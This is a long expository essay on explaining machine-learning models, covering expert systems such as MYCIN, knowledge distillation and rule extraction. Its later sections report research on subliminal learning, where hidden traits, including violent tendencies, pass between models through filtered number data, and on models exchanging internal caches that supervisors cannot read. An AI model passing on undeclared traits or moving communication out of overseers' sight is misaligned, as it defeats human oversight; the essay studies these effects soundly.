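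For an NP-complete problem, a "yes" is easy to verify once somebody proposes a solution. For example, naming the loss of her guarantor and a default is enough to show that two changes would reverse Dana's approval. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" is easy to verify, because a single counterexample is enough. One refused applicant who shares the proposed features disproves a sufficient reason, but proving one requires ruling out every such applicant. Finding a small reason in a network belongs to the still harder class Σ₂ᵖ because it combines both difficulties, and even a correct guess is hard to confirm. Counting problems belong to the class #P. If the bank knows only that an applicant has a high income, three of the four ways to fill in the rest lead to approval, but such counts take a great deal of computation when there are many features.

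The second question Barceló and colleagues studied is about the smallest reason, which for Dana is the guarantor, and not about minimal reasons, of which Dana has two. In a decision tree, the removal method finds a minimal reason quickly, because each check is quick, but it may miss the smallest one, which is NP-complete to find. In a linear model, it is enough to rank the features by how much each contributes to the decision and test the top k.

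These results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than trees and linear models. They don't rank trees against linear models overall, because linear models do better on small reasons and trees do better on counting. Barceló and colleagues also proved that the question about reversing a decision is easier to answer for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, under further assumptions that include a limit on the precision of the weights.

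These results concern the worst case. A particular network may be much easier to analyse than the hardest one of its size, and Barceló and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. The definition of a sufficient reason also requires the decision to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. A reason that only had to hold for real applicants might be shorter.

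The questions become harder again when they concern every case at once. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) deals with sets of features that always settle the decision, whatever values those features take. At the bank, only the full set of three features does this. For example, the bank can't decide on an applicant with a low income if it knows her record but not whether she has a guarantor. The paper proves that checking such a set is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in coNP, even for linear models. The values of the fixed features are known when the check concerns one applicant, but checking all applicants requires a search through the possible values for a total so close to the threshold that the remaining features could put it on either side.

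### Why a cheap or short reason can fail

None of these proofs is about people, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability. A linear model might, for example, approve a loan if an applicant answers yes to at least 60 of 100 questions. For someone who answered yes to all of them, a computer can quickly find a minimal reason for the approval, but each minimal reason lists 60 answers, and there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such reasons. Nobody could learn much from a list of 60 answers, yet the model is easy to understand because a single sentence describes it completely. In this example, how hard a reason is to compute and how long it is are both poor guides to what people can understand.

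Short reasons cause other problems. If the bank tells Dana only that it approved her because of her guarantor, she may conclude that she needs one and keep asking her brother to sign for loans she could get alone. The reason is correct, minimal and as small as possible, but it leaves out the other route to approval. She also can't learn from it why the bank trusts guarantors, just as the customer imagined by Chaput and colleagues couldn't learn why the bank had chosen the figure of 1500.

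A short reason is also only as meaningful as the features in it. If a network classifies scans from individual pixels, a minimal reason is a set of pixels, and even a set of five would mean little to a doctor who can't tell what they depict. People may not find simpler rules more convincing, either. Páez cites a 2018 experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, with 390 participants, whose results cast doubt on that assumption.

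## Expert systems that explained themselves by their rules

Expert systems were a long practical test of rules as explanations. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It stored specialists' knowledge as about 450 if-then rules, which anyone could print and read one by one. Its builders expected doctors to accept the advice more readily if they could see the rules behind it, and expected students to learn from the same rules. Doctors could call up the rules, but the rules turned out to be poor teaching material.

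### Replaying the chain of rules

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried each rule that could lead to a conclusion about the organism's identity. If one of a rule's conditions had not yet been settled, settling it became a new goal, which the program pursued by trying further rules or asking the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program stored every goal and every rule it tried in a tree. When the doctor typed WHY, the program moved up the tree and printed the rule that needed the answer. When the doctor typed HOW, it moved down and printed the rules that had produced a result. All the rules were built from the same 60 or so basic functions, and each function had a sentence template with blanks, so the program could put even a new rule into English.

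In one consultation, the program's fifteenth question asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program answered that this would help determine the category of the organism. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under rule 37, those findings, together with an infection caught outside hospital, would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

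When the doctor typed WHY again, the program explained the next goal up, which was to identify the organism using rule 3, and this required its category. The doctor then asked HOW it had reached its conclusion about oxygen. The program cited rule 27, which had given a certainty of 0.8 that the organism grows with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it grows only without it. When the doctor asked HOW it knew the result of the staining test, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

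These answers are derivations, and they are faithful because they come from the record of the rules the program used. But WHY could only mean "which rule needs this fact, and what does the rule conclude?" A doctor who doubted rule 37 itself could get no further explanation. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, adds that novices and system designers got the same answers, and that the explanations included rules written only for the program's internal bookkeeping.

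### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had joined the MYCIN project in 1975, used its rules for the harder task of teaching medical students. His program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes how a student played the consultant on a case, asking for findings and proposing organisms, while GUIDON compared each step with MYCIN's own solution. GUIDON drew its medical knowledge from MYCIN and used about 200 separate rules to guide the teaching. Clancey found the medical rules a good basis for a tutor but "not sufficient in themselves" for students. One problem was that about a fifth of the 450 rules typically reached a conclusion in any one case, which left some 90 rules to discuss.

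A worse problem appeared in a session that Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, calls pivotal. The student proposed *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis, because the patient was 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this organism, even though MYCIN had a rule linking it to ages 15 to 55. MYCIN had not yet determined whether the rule's other conditions were met, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON rejected a reasonable answer.

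GUIDON could not identify which condition in a rule was the real evidence. Another of MYCIN's rules suggests pneumococcus, a different bacterium, if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking whether a child drinks, and is not itself evidence. Both rules list age as one condition among several, and a reader needs some medical knowledge to see that it serves a different purpose in each.

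Clancey then went through MYCIN's rules to find out what else they lacked. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) takes as its main example a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. Anyone can apply the rule, but it doesn't mention that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and discolours them for life. A doctor who knows this also knows to break the rule when a child could die from an infection that no other available drug can treat, because blackened teeth are better than death. A student who has only the rule can't work that out. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that when he arrived at the project, he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't see why it was correct.

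The rules also lacked a strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. In one consultation, question 34 was about alcoholism and question 38 was about removal of the spleen. Both were relevant to pneumococcus, but questions about other organisms came in between. If a student had asked why one question came before another, the answer would often have been that someone had entered its rule earlier. Doctors group their questions around the diseases they suspect, so a student who copied MYCIN's order would learn a bad habit.

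Finally, the rules skipped the general ideas that connect a finding to a diagnosis. One rule goes straight from a low white blood cell count to three bacteria, *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*. Clancey fills in the missing steps. A low count means leukopenia, a shortage of white cells, which weakens the immune system. This leaves the patient open to infection by organisms that already live in the body, and these three are among them. MYCIN had no entry for leukopenia, and no rule recorded that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar case from drug therapy, a rule that pairs two antibiotics but doesn't include the fact that they work better together.

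Clancey mostly rejects the idea that the engineers should have written the missing steps into the rules. A doctor can't directly confirm many of the causal steps, such as the route by which a bacterium reached the brain, and often infers them from the diagnosis afterwards. A student needs the causal story to make sense of a new rule, but reasoning through it for every patient would be slow. The doctors who supplied the rules no longer used the story. When Clancey asked them to justify rules they followed, very often they couldn't, or their reasons came slowly and tentatively. This fits what Michie and Hayes-Michie thought about specialists who were sure they could state their rules, except that these specialists had stated the rules and often couldn't give the reasons for them.

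Anyone can read the tetracycline rule and see that it contains no reason. Clancey's claim that students would learn more if they had the reason needs a control group, and he had none. He named a suitable test, whether the student looks for the relevant facts and draws proper conclusions in new and difficult cases, but his 1986 review of the project reports no trial that compared GUIDON's students with others. Nobody measured the explanatory effect of MYCIN's rules, so it is unknown. I expect it was above zero, since a student who knows 90 relevant rules knows something.

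### Three ways to supply what was missing

Southwick uses the example of a clogged fuel filter to show what the later systems tried to add. A program in MYCIN's style can report that the engine spluttered and that spluttering is a sign of a clogged filter. A system that explained its strategy would add that it checked the fuel system first because the symptoms suggested a fault there. A system that explained causes would add that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

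NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, supplied a strategy for diagnosis. He and a colleague recorded Tim Beckett, a Stanford doctor known as a good teacher, and noticed that much of his advice contained no medical terms. Beckett told students to ask general questions early and to consider other important possibilities before focusing on infections. Clancey wrote such advice as 75 metarules, rules about how to use the medical knowledge, and grouped them into 29 tasks. Under one metarule, the program pursues any unusual causes of a disease. It looks these up in a separate body of medical knowledge, where diseases form a tree from general to specific.

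Because the strategy was written down, NEOMYCIN could explain it. When a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had been in hospital recently, the program could answer that it was filling out the picture by looking at her medical history. Clancey reports that Beckett's best student visibly followed the procedure Beckett taught, and calls this an existence proof. It proves that a student can reason this way, but the best student in a class may do well under any teacher, and this one learned from Beckett, not NEOMYCIN.

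The repair also recreated the problem at a higher level, because the metarules had an order of their own and the reasons for it were often as hidden as MYCIN's had been. NEOMYCIN still lacked the causal justifications, which Clancey left out on purpose because he thought strategy was limited enough to write down completely, while a causal explanation can always go one step deeper. Asking why the tetracycline rule holds, for example, leads to chemical bonding within a few questions.

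William Swartout's XPLAIN (1981) could justify a program's rules because it generated them itself, instead of relying on an engineer to write them by hand. As Southwick describes it, the engineer gives the system a model of the field, made of facts and causal relationships, and general principles for solving problems in it. A program generator uses these to write the advisory program and records which facts and principles lie behind each part. Swartout's main example was an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in large doses. The program lowers the dose for a patient with high calcium in the blood. Replaying its steps would only repeat that instruction, but XPLAIN could use its record to explain that calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with a lot of one can tolerate less of the other.

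This is the cleanest of the repairs because the program is generated from its justification, rather than having one added later. But someone must first write a causal model complete enough to generate a working program. That is practical for a well-understood drug, but much harder where specialists can't give the reasons for their own rules, or where a rule is based on a correlation that nobody understands.

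Michael Wick and William Thompson (1992) instead separated the explanation from the reasoning. Their motive, according to Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, was that people who explain a complex decision tend to reconstruct a story that fits the listener rather than recite their steps in order. Wick and Thompson built a second program, REX, to compose such a story from its own knowledge of the field. In their example, an expert system has diagnosed the problem with a concrete dam under excessive load. REX's account starts with soil washing out from beneath the dam, which broke the drainage pipes. Water then drained too slowly, pressure built up underneath, and the dam began to slide downstream. The expert system need not have considered these facts in that order, or used all of them.

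Nirenburg and colleagues reject this kind of after-the-fact rationale, but its value, like that of Páez's proxies, depends on its purpose. REX's story can help an engineer repair the dam if it is correct about the dam, even where it departs from the program's steps. For an inspector deciding whether to trust the program on the next dam, it could be worse than no explanation, because a good story makes a lucky guess look like sound reasoning.

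By 1993 Clancey thought that all this work, including his own, rested on the mistaken idea that experts had knowledge in their heads and the system passed it down to people who lacked it. He no longer saw an explanation as something to deliver, and pointed to research that treated it as something people build together, much as Chaput and colleagues later did. Clancey wrote that if he could start again, he would show students some cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenge them to find new cases in the clinic that it would get wrong and explain why. This is a good exercise, and it would also have worked as a test, since students can't reliably find such cases without understanding the assumptions behind the rules.

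### The human window

Clancey's rules were short but lacked background, whereas the chess programs of Michie and his circle had problems with size. Michie thought people can use a body of knowledge only if it falls within what he called the human window, between forms that demand too much memory and forms that demand too much calculation.

Thompson's endgame table, with its four million entries, relies on memory. A player reading one entry per second nonstop would need 46 days to get through it, and would then have to remember it all. Playing by calculation requires remembering only the rules of chess and the instruction to try every line of play. But if each side has about 20 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for both sides leads to 20⁶, or 64 million, positions, which would take two years to examine at one per second. The right kind of computer can play well by either method, but a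 person needs a moderate number of ideas that each take a moderate amount of working out.

Learned decision trees can be too hard for people to understand even though each question in them is simple. Michie set Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, the problem of recognising from features of the board whether the side with the knight is lost in the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan's learning program ID3 produced trees that classified the positions correctly, but chess experts couldn't follow them. The 83-node tree that Michie called useless had the same fault. If its questions are all yes-or-no and the 83 nodes include the final verdicts, it has 41 questions and 42 verdicts. Following it for one position is easy and might take half a dozen questions, but learning the whole tree is hard because nothing connects the 42 routes.

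MYCIN's replies to WHY had the same weakness. They showed the route through the rules for one patient, which was easy to read, but a student who had seen many such routes still lacked the ideas that would organise them. Shapiro's eight intermediate ideas, which came from a chess master, gave names to the middle steps in reasoning about the endgame, as "leukopenia" would have done in MYCIN. A person could then learn a few small pieces first and how they fit together afterwards.

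One of MYCIN's rules divides the protein level in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives each range its own certainty factors for bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular meningitis. Clancey calls the rule formidable. The expert's version was that he thought of viral meningitis when the level was below 40 and of the other three types when it was above 100. His version loses some of the detail, including everything between 40 and 100, but a student can remember it.

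The evidence for the window from this period is weak. Michie and his colleagues relied on the reactions of the few chess experts they worked with. These experts knew which tree was which, and in Shapiro's case they had helped build the better one. If an expert can't follow a tree, that is good evidence that the tree is hard, since a beginner is unlikely to do better. But it is little evidence of how large a tree can get before people can't follow it, or of whether Shapiro's version would have improved anyone's chess. Researchers tested a measurable version of the window only decades later.

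### Did poor explanations drive users away?

Chaput and colleagues write that people judged the explanations of expert systems to be weak, and that this was a significant reason for abandoning the systems. They base this on an analysis by Swartout and Johanna Moore, not on records of use. The claim is plausible, since doctors put the ability to explain advice at the top of what they wanted from a computer adviser when Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's original author, surveyed them around 1980. But what people ask for in a survey can be quite different from their reasons for using or dropping a program.

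MYCIN is a poor example of an abandoned system, because no hospital ever used it routinely. It had many other problems that better explanations would not have fixed. It ran on a research computer that wasn't connected to patients' records, so the doctor had to type in the answers, and one published consultation had not finished by question 39. It also covered only a few kinds of infection.

Some systems of the same type did find regular users. PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests and was built with MYCIN's rule machinery, went into daily use at a San Francisco hospital. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, a system of several thousand rules, through much of the 1980s to work out the parts for customers' orders. Both did a narrow, repetitive job for people who could check the result. These cases show that some people would use a system whose explanations were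 only its rules. Better explanations might still have won more users, but testing that would require comparing similar workplaces with and without them.

The missing reasons may have done more harm to the people who had to maintain the rules. Turning MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who had written them, who had to work out what individual conditions were for. Clancey doubted that a doctor new to the project could safely change the protein table without first being told why its numbers were right.

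## Passing knowledge from one network to another

The builders of expert systems wrote knowledge down so that people could read it. An engineer who only needs a second network to do what the first one does can instead train it on the first network's outputs. No person has to understand the knowledge being transferred, and researchers can measure how much of it the second network learns.

### Distillation step by step

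Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Averaging the predictions of many networks usually gives better answers than any one of them, but running them all for every user takes a lot of computation, which Hinton and colleagues wanted to avoid. They treated a network's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of a different shape can also learn. They suspected that identifying this knowledge with the network's weights, which don't fit a network of another shape, had kept people from finding a solution sooner.

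Suppose the teacher sorts photographs into cars, trucks and carrots, and gives a photograph of a BMW the scores 5, 3 and 0. The following formula turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for class i, and T is a number called the temperature. We divide each score by T, exponentiate it, and divide by the total for all classes. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 169.5. At T = 4, the scores shrink to 1.25, 0.75 and 0, and the exponentials are 3.49, 2.12 and 1.

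| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Probability at T = 4 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary label | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Distillation then takes three steps:

1. Run the teacher on a set of inputs, with or without labels, and soften its outputs with a temperature above 1.
2. Run the student on the same inputs at the same temperature, and adjust its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
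3. Set the student's temperature back to 1 for normal use.

Hinton and colleagues found that when the correct labels are available, it is better to train the student on those too, but to give them less weight than the teacher's outputs.

The teacher's smaller probabilities show the student how the teacher generalises. A label treats "truck" and "carrot" as equally wrong for a BMW, whereas the teacher's outputs show that "truck" is a much more likely mistake. In training, the push on each of the student's scores is proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If an untrained student gives each class a probability of 0.33, the label pushes "car" up by 0.67 and both other classes down by 0.33. The softened outputs push "car" up by 0.20 and "carrot" down by 0.18 but hardly move "truck", so the student learns something about trucks from a picture of a car.

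Softening matters because a good teacher network often gives nearly all the probability to one answer. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that gets a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the other way round. These differences show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at T = 1 probabilities this small have almost no effect on training.

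On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained only on labels, but 74 when it also learned to match the large network's outputs at T = 20. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after the researchers raised one number whose low value had made the answer "3" too unlikely. They tuned that number on the test images, so the second figure is somewhat inflated. The student had learned the shape of a 3 entirely from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

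The method also worked on speech. A single network identified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten networks raised this to 61.1%. One distilled network reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain with a tenth of the computation needed to run all ten.

### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

All these figures measure accuracy, but a student can be accurate without high fidelity to its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, mostly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. When the teacher was made of five networks, the most faithful student gave the same answer as the teacher on only 86% of new pictures.

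Even 86% agreement overstates how much the student copied, because two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students in the same way from an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

When the teacher and student had the same design, the student sometimes did better than the teacher, which is possible only if the student has failed to copy the teacher exactly. Adding artificial pictures to the training set made these students more faithful to the teacher but less accurate. With a stronger teacher, fidelity and accuracy tended to rise together, though the most faithful student was not always the most accurate.

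A student of the same design as its teacher could in principle match it perfectly, so the shortfall came from the training rather than the student's size. In one experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of its own training pictures after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. A mixture with 25% of the teacher's weights didn't help, but with 37.5% the student reached nearly full agreement. Starting from the teacher's weights from before its training made no difference, and agreement on new pictures was about 77% either way.

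On an easier task, with a small network and handwritten digits, agreement exceeded 99%. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that when training data are scarce, students that match the teacher more closely gain more from distillation, although fidelity was always below 100%. Matching the teacher seems to help, but a student can do well without matching it closely. The mismatch may not matter to an engineer who wants an accurate model that takes little compute to run, but it should concern anyone who studies the student to understand the teacher, because on 14% of the pictures they would be explaining an answer the teacher didn't give.

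### Distilling language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest way to distil one is to train the student on text the teacher has generated, but this passes on only the tokens the teacher produced. Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student much more information at each position.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text it is trained on. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) give the student the first 64 tokens of a document and have it continue. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position of the continuation, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore gets corrections on its own sentences, including bad ones that the teacher would not have written.

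The quantity that training reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each position it is

Σ_v p_S(v) · log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v. It is zero when they agree everywhere, and it isn't symmetrical. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the student gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the divergence is 1.61. If the figures are the other way round, it is only 0.64. Training is therefore harder on a student that writes what the teacher would avoid than on one that leaves out something the teacher might write.

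Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use on-policy distillation after a model's initial training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites versions for reasoning over long texts and for models that handle images. The probabilities that pass on a skill can also pass on other things.

### Traits in data that does not mention them

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. The later study *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) prints a typical reply from such a teacher: 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers filtered the replies and trained a student on them. The student started from the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls.

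MeteoWeb's Italian news article *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that, with models based on GPT-4.1, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, compared with 12% without the training. Some students trained on numbers from badly behaved teachers called for violence or crime, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

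An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's score for a certain number pattern is a + b, and its score for owls is b. The teacher is the same model with b raised to 1, so both of its scores are 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on numbers and has gained half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the owl score were a − b instead, the same training would leave the student's preference at 0.

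Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's base model and trains on the teacher's outputs moves in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for that direction inside Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like one fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar list. When they removed the list from the teacher while it was generating numbers, the preference almost entirely failed to pass to the student. When they reversed the student's change along the student's own list, over half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

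The link between numbers and animals seems to be an accident of each model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the weights of the shared base model made the transfer stronger, which would be odd if the numbers had a meaning. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) shifted a model's favourite animal without a teacher, by training it on random numbers and skipping carefully chosen ones. The numbers that worked differed from model to model.

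This explains why Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a starting model. Tang and colleagues have since found that a shared start is not strictly necessary, but that without one the effect through numbers is usually tiny. They ran thousands of trials on Pythia, a family of small research models, and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every control student. With a shared model, this happened for 97% of students, and the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, it happened for 19%, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

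Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, found that shared starting weights did not improve fidelity. The findings probably differ because the teacher in Stanton's study had moved far from its random starting weights, while a teacher made to favor owls is a finished model with one extra instruction or a little extra training. Stanton's mixing experiment also showed that a student copies well when it starts close enough to the teacher's final weights.

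On-policy distillation removes much of the protection that a different starting model gives. In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, every student picked up some of the preference, and students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even if no animal appears in the text, and a teacher with a preference for bears raises it. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost vanished. Small probabilities like those that taught Hinton's student about 3s can also carry a preference that a person who checks only the text will miss.

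Subliminal learning through numbers is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. In the setting that worked best with Qwen's default opening instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test kept that instruction, but in only 12.9% when the test had no opening instruction, not far above the original model's 8.9%. They found no transfer with Llama 3.1, and none when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer in a Pythia model by adjusting all the weights.

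A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used teachers that either loved or hated cats. The students picked up only the topic. They named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers if the teacher loved cats and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, however, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher told to prefer emerald raised the student's tendency to answer "green" more than its tendency to answer "emerald".

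These experiments show that reading the training data is a poor way to find out what a student will learn from it. But a preference for owls is hardly knowledge, and the experiments don't show that a student could learn medicine from lists of numbers.

### Exchanging internal activity instead of text

Models can also share information while they work on a task, without further training. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), every deployed system of cooperating language models exchanges ordinary text, because text is the only representation all the models have in common. But text is slow, since the sender has to produce it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it. It also leaves out whatever the sender computed but didn't write.

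The alternative is to send part of the model's working memory. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each token at each layer in a key-value cache, which it uses when it writes. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes the simplest transfer, in which the receiver uses the sender's cache directly, layer by layer. The two caches must have the same shape, as they do in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Both models have 36 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each 128 numbers long, for a total of 2 × 8 × 128 × 36 = 73,728 numbers per token.

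Two models whose caches have the same shape may still use the numbers in them differently. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned translation. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a small network to translate the sender's cache and merge the result with the receiver's. Average accuracy was about 3.1–5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text, and the answers came 2.5 times as fast. This method matches the caches position by position, so both models need matching inputs. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) proposes removing this requirement by compressing the sender's whole cache into a fixed-size summary.

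The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled 2026 study in which the internal channel matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit which found that a team's overall accuracy doesn't show how much the internal message contributed, so models can appear to communicate while passing little useful information. A good check is to replace the message with one about a different question and see whether the answers get worse.

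People can no longer follow the exchange. If one model sends another a 20-token sentence with a mistake in it, a supervisor can find the mistake, but in Qwen3-8B's cache the same 20 tokens are about 1.5 million numbers. The sender could also write a sentence for the supervisor, but the receiver would not be working from it, so the supervisor would have the same problem as with REX's story about the dam. Text doesn't guarantee that people can follow everything being passed on, as the number lists show, but it lets them catch visible mistakes.

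### When copying succeeds without an explanation

Hinton's digit experiment has the same form as a test of the explanatory effect. One student learned from labelled examples, while another also got the teacher's softened outputs and made 72 fewer errors on 10,000 new cases. The softened outputs arguably explained the digits to the student, in the broad sense of the word, but they would do very little for a person. Someone who sees 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15 beside a photograph of a BMW learns only that it looks more like a truck than a carrot. A machine student's success is therefore weak evidence that a person would learn from the same material, which matters when researchers use machine students to grade explanations meant for people.

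Copying also leaves the knowledge as hard to interpret as before. A doctor who wants to learn from a diagnostic model is no better off with a smaller network that does the same job. Successful copying does not support Omicini's claim that machines need symbolic explanations from one another, at least when the aim is only to pass on a skill. His worry about insincere agents looks stronger, though, because a model that learns from another's outputs can acquire a trait that nobody declared.

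Sometimes researchers can put into words what one model has passed to another. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started from a teacher's number lists and looked for an instruction that would make the original model likely to produce them. They first found a string of numbers that works in place of an instruction. They then asked the model to repeat its instructions as text, built the reply sentence by sentence, and kept the sentences that best predicted the teacher's lists. With Qwen2.5-7B, the recovered text named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Of the eight established methods they compared, one named the animal 7 times and the other seven never did.

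For one set of number lists, the recovered instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats", which anyone can read. Hu and colleagues tested the recovered instructions by giving them to the original model. It named the right animal in 88% of answers, compared with 98% when given the teacher's real instruction and 4% when given none. But these teachers had got their preference from a few sentences, so there was a written instruction to recover. The method was less reliable when the researchers created the preference by changing the teacher's internal activity directly. Hinton's network learned to recognise a 3 from thousands of pictures, and there may be no short description of what it learned.

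## Turning a trained network into rules or formulas

When a network has learned from data instead of a written instruction, researchers need a program that turns what the network learned into rules, trees or formulas after training. These can give their own answers on new cases, so researchers can measure their fidelity, or how closely those answers match the network's.

### From one unit to a rule

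The simplest case is a single unit. Suppose it has three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, with weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0, and it switches on if the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to more than 3. One input is never enough, because the largest weight is 2.1. Any two are enough, because the smallest pair, A and C, adds up to 3.9. The unit is therefore equivalent to the rule "at least two of A, B and C", which has a fidelity of 1. The rule leaves out the exact weights, but any three weights between 1.5 and 3 would give the same answers.

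Specialists call this an m-of-n rule. Expressing it in a language that has only "if this and this, then" takes three rules, one for A and B, one for A and C, and one for B and C. "At least five of ten" is a single m-of-n rule, but in the simpler language it takes 252 rules, one for each way of choosing five inputs from ten. A decision tree that tests one input at a time would need 461 tests. The size of a translation therefore depends on the language used as well as on what the network learned.

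When the weights are very unequal, counting is not enough. Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Knowledge-driven Distillation and Explanation of Black-box Models*, propose keeping the weights and the threshold in the rule. Their example is a score sheet that Florida uses in sentencing, where prison is compulsory above 44 points. Possession of cocaine as the main offence adds 16 points, a moderate injury to a victim 18, and failure to appear in court 4. Someone with all three has 38 points, so prison is not compulsory. The same policy would be far longer if written with only "and" and "or". This kind of rule is close to a unit of a network, though, and it is readable because people know what each input means.

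### Reading the weights

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) turned whole networks into m-of-n rules. Their method groups the weights entering each unit and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then drops any group that can't affect the result, readjusts the thresholds and writes out what remains.

In one of their examples, a unit has seven inputs, and averaging leaves three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. If the threshold is 11, two large weights are enough, because they add up to 12.2. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never matter, and the unit's rule is "at least two of the three inputs with large weights".

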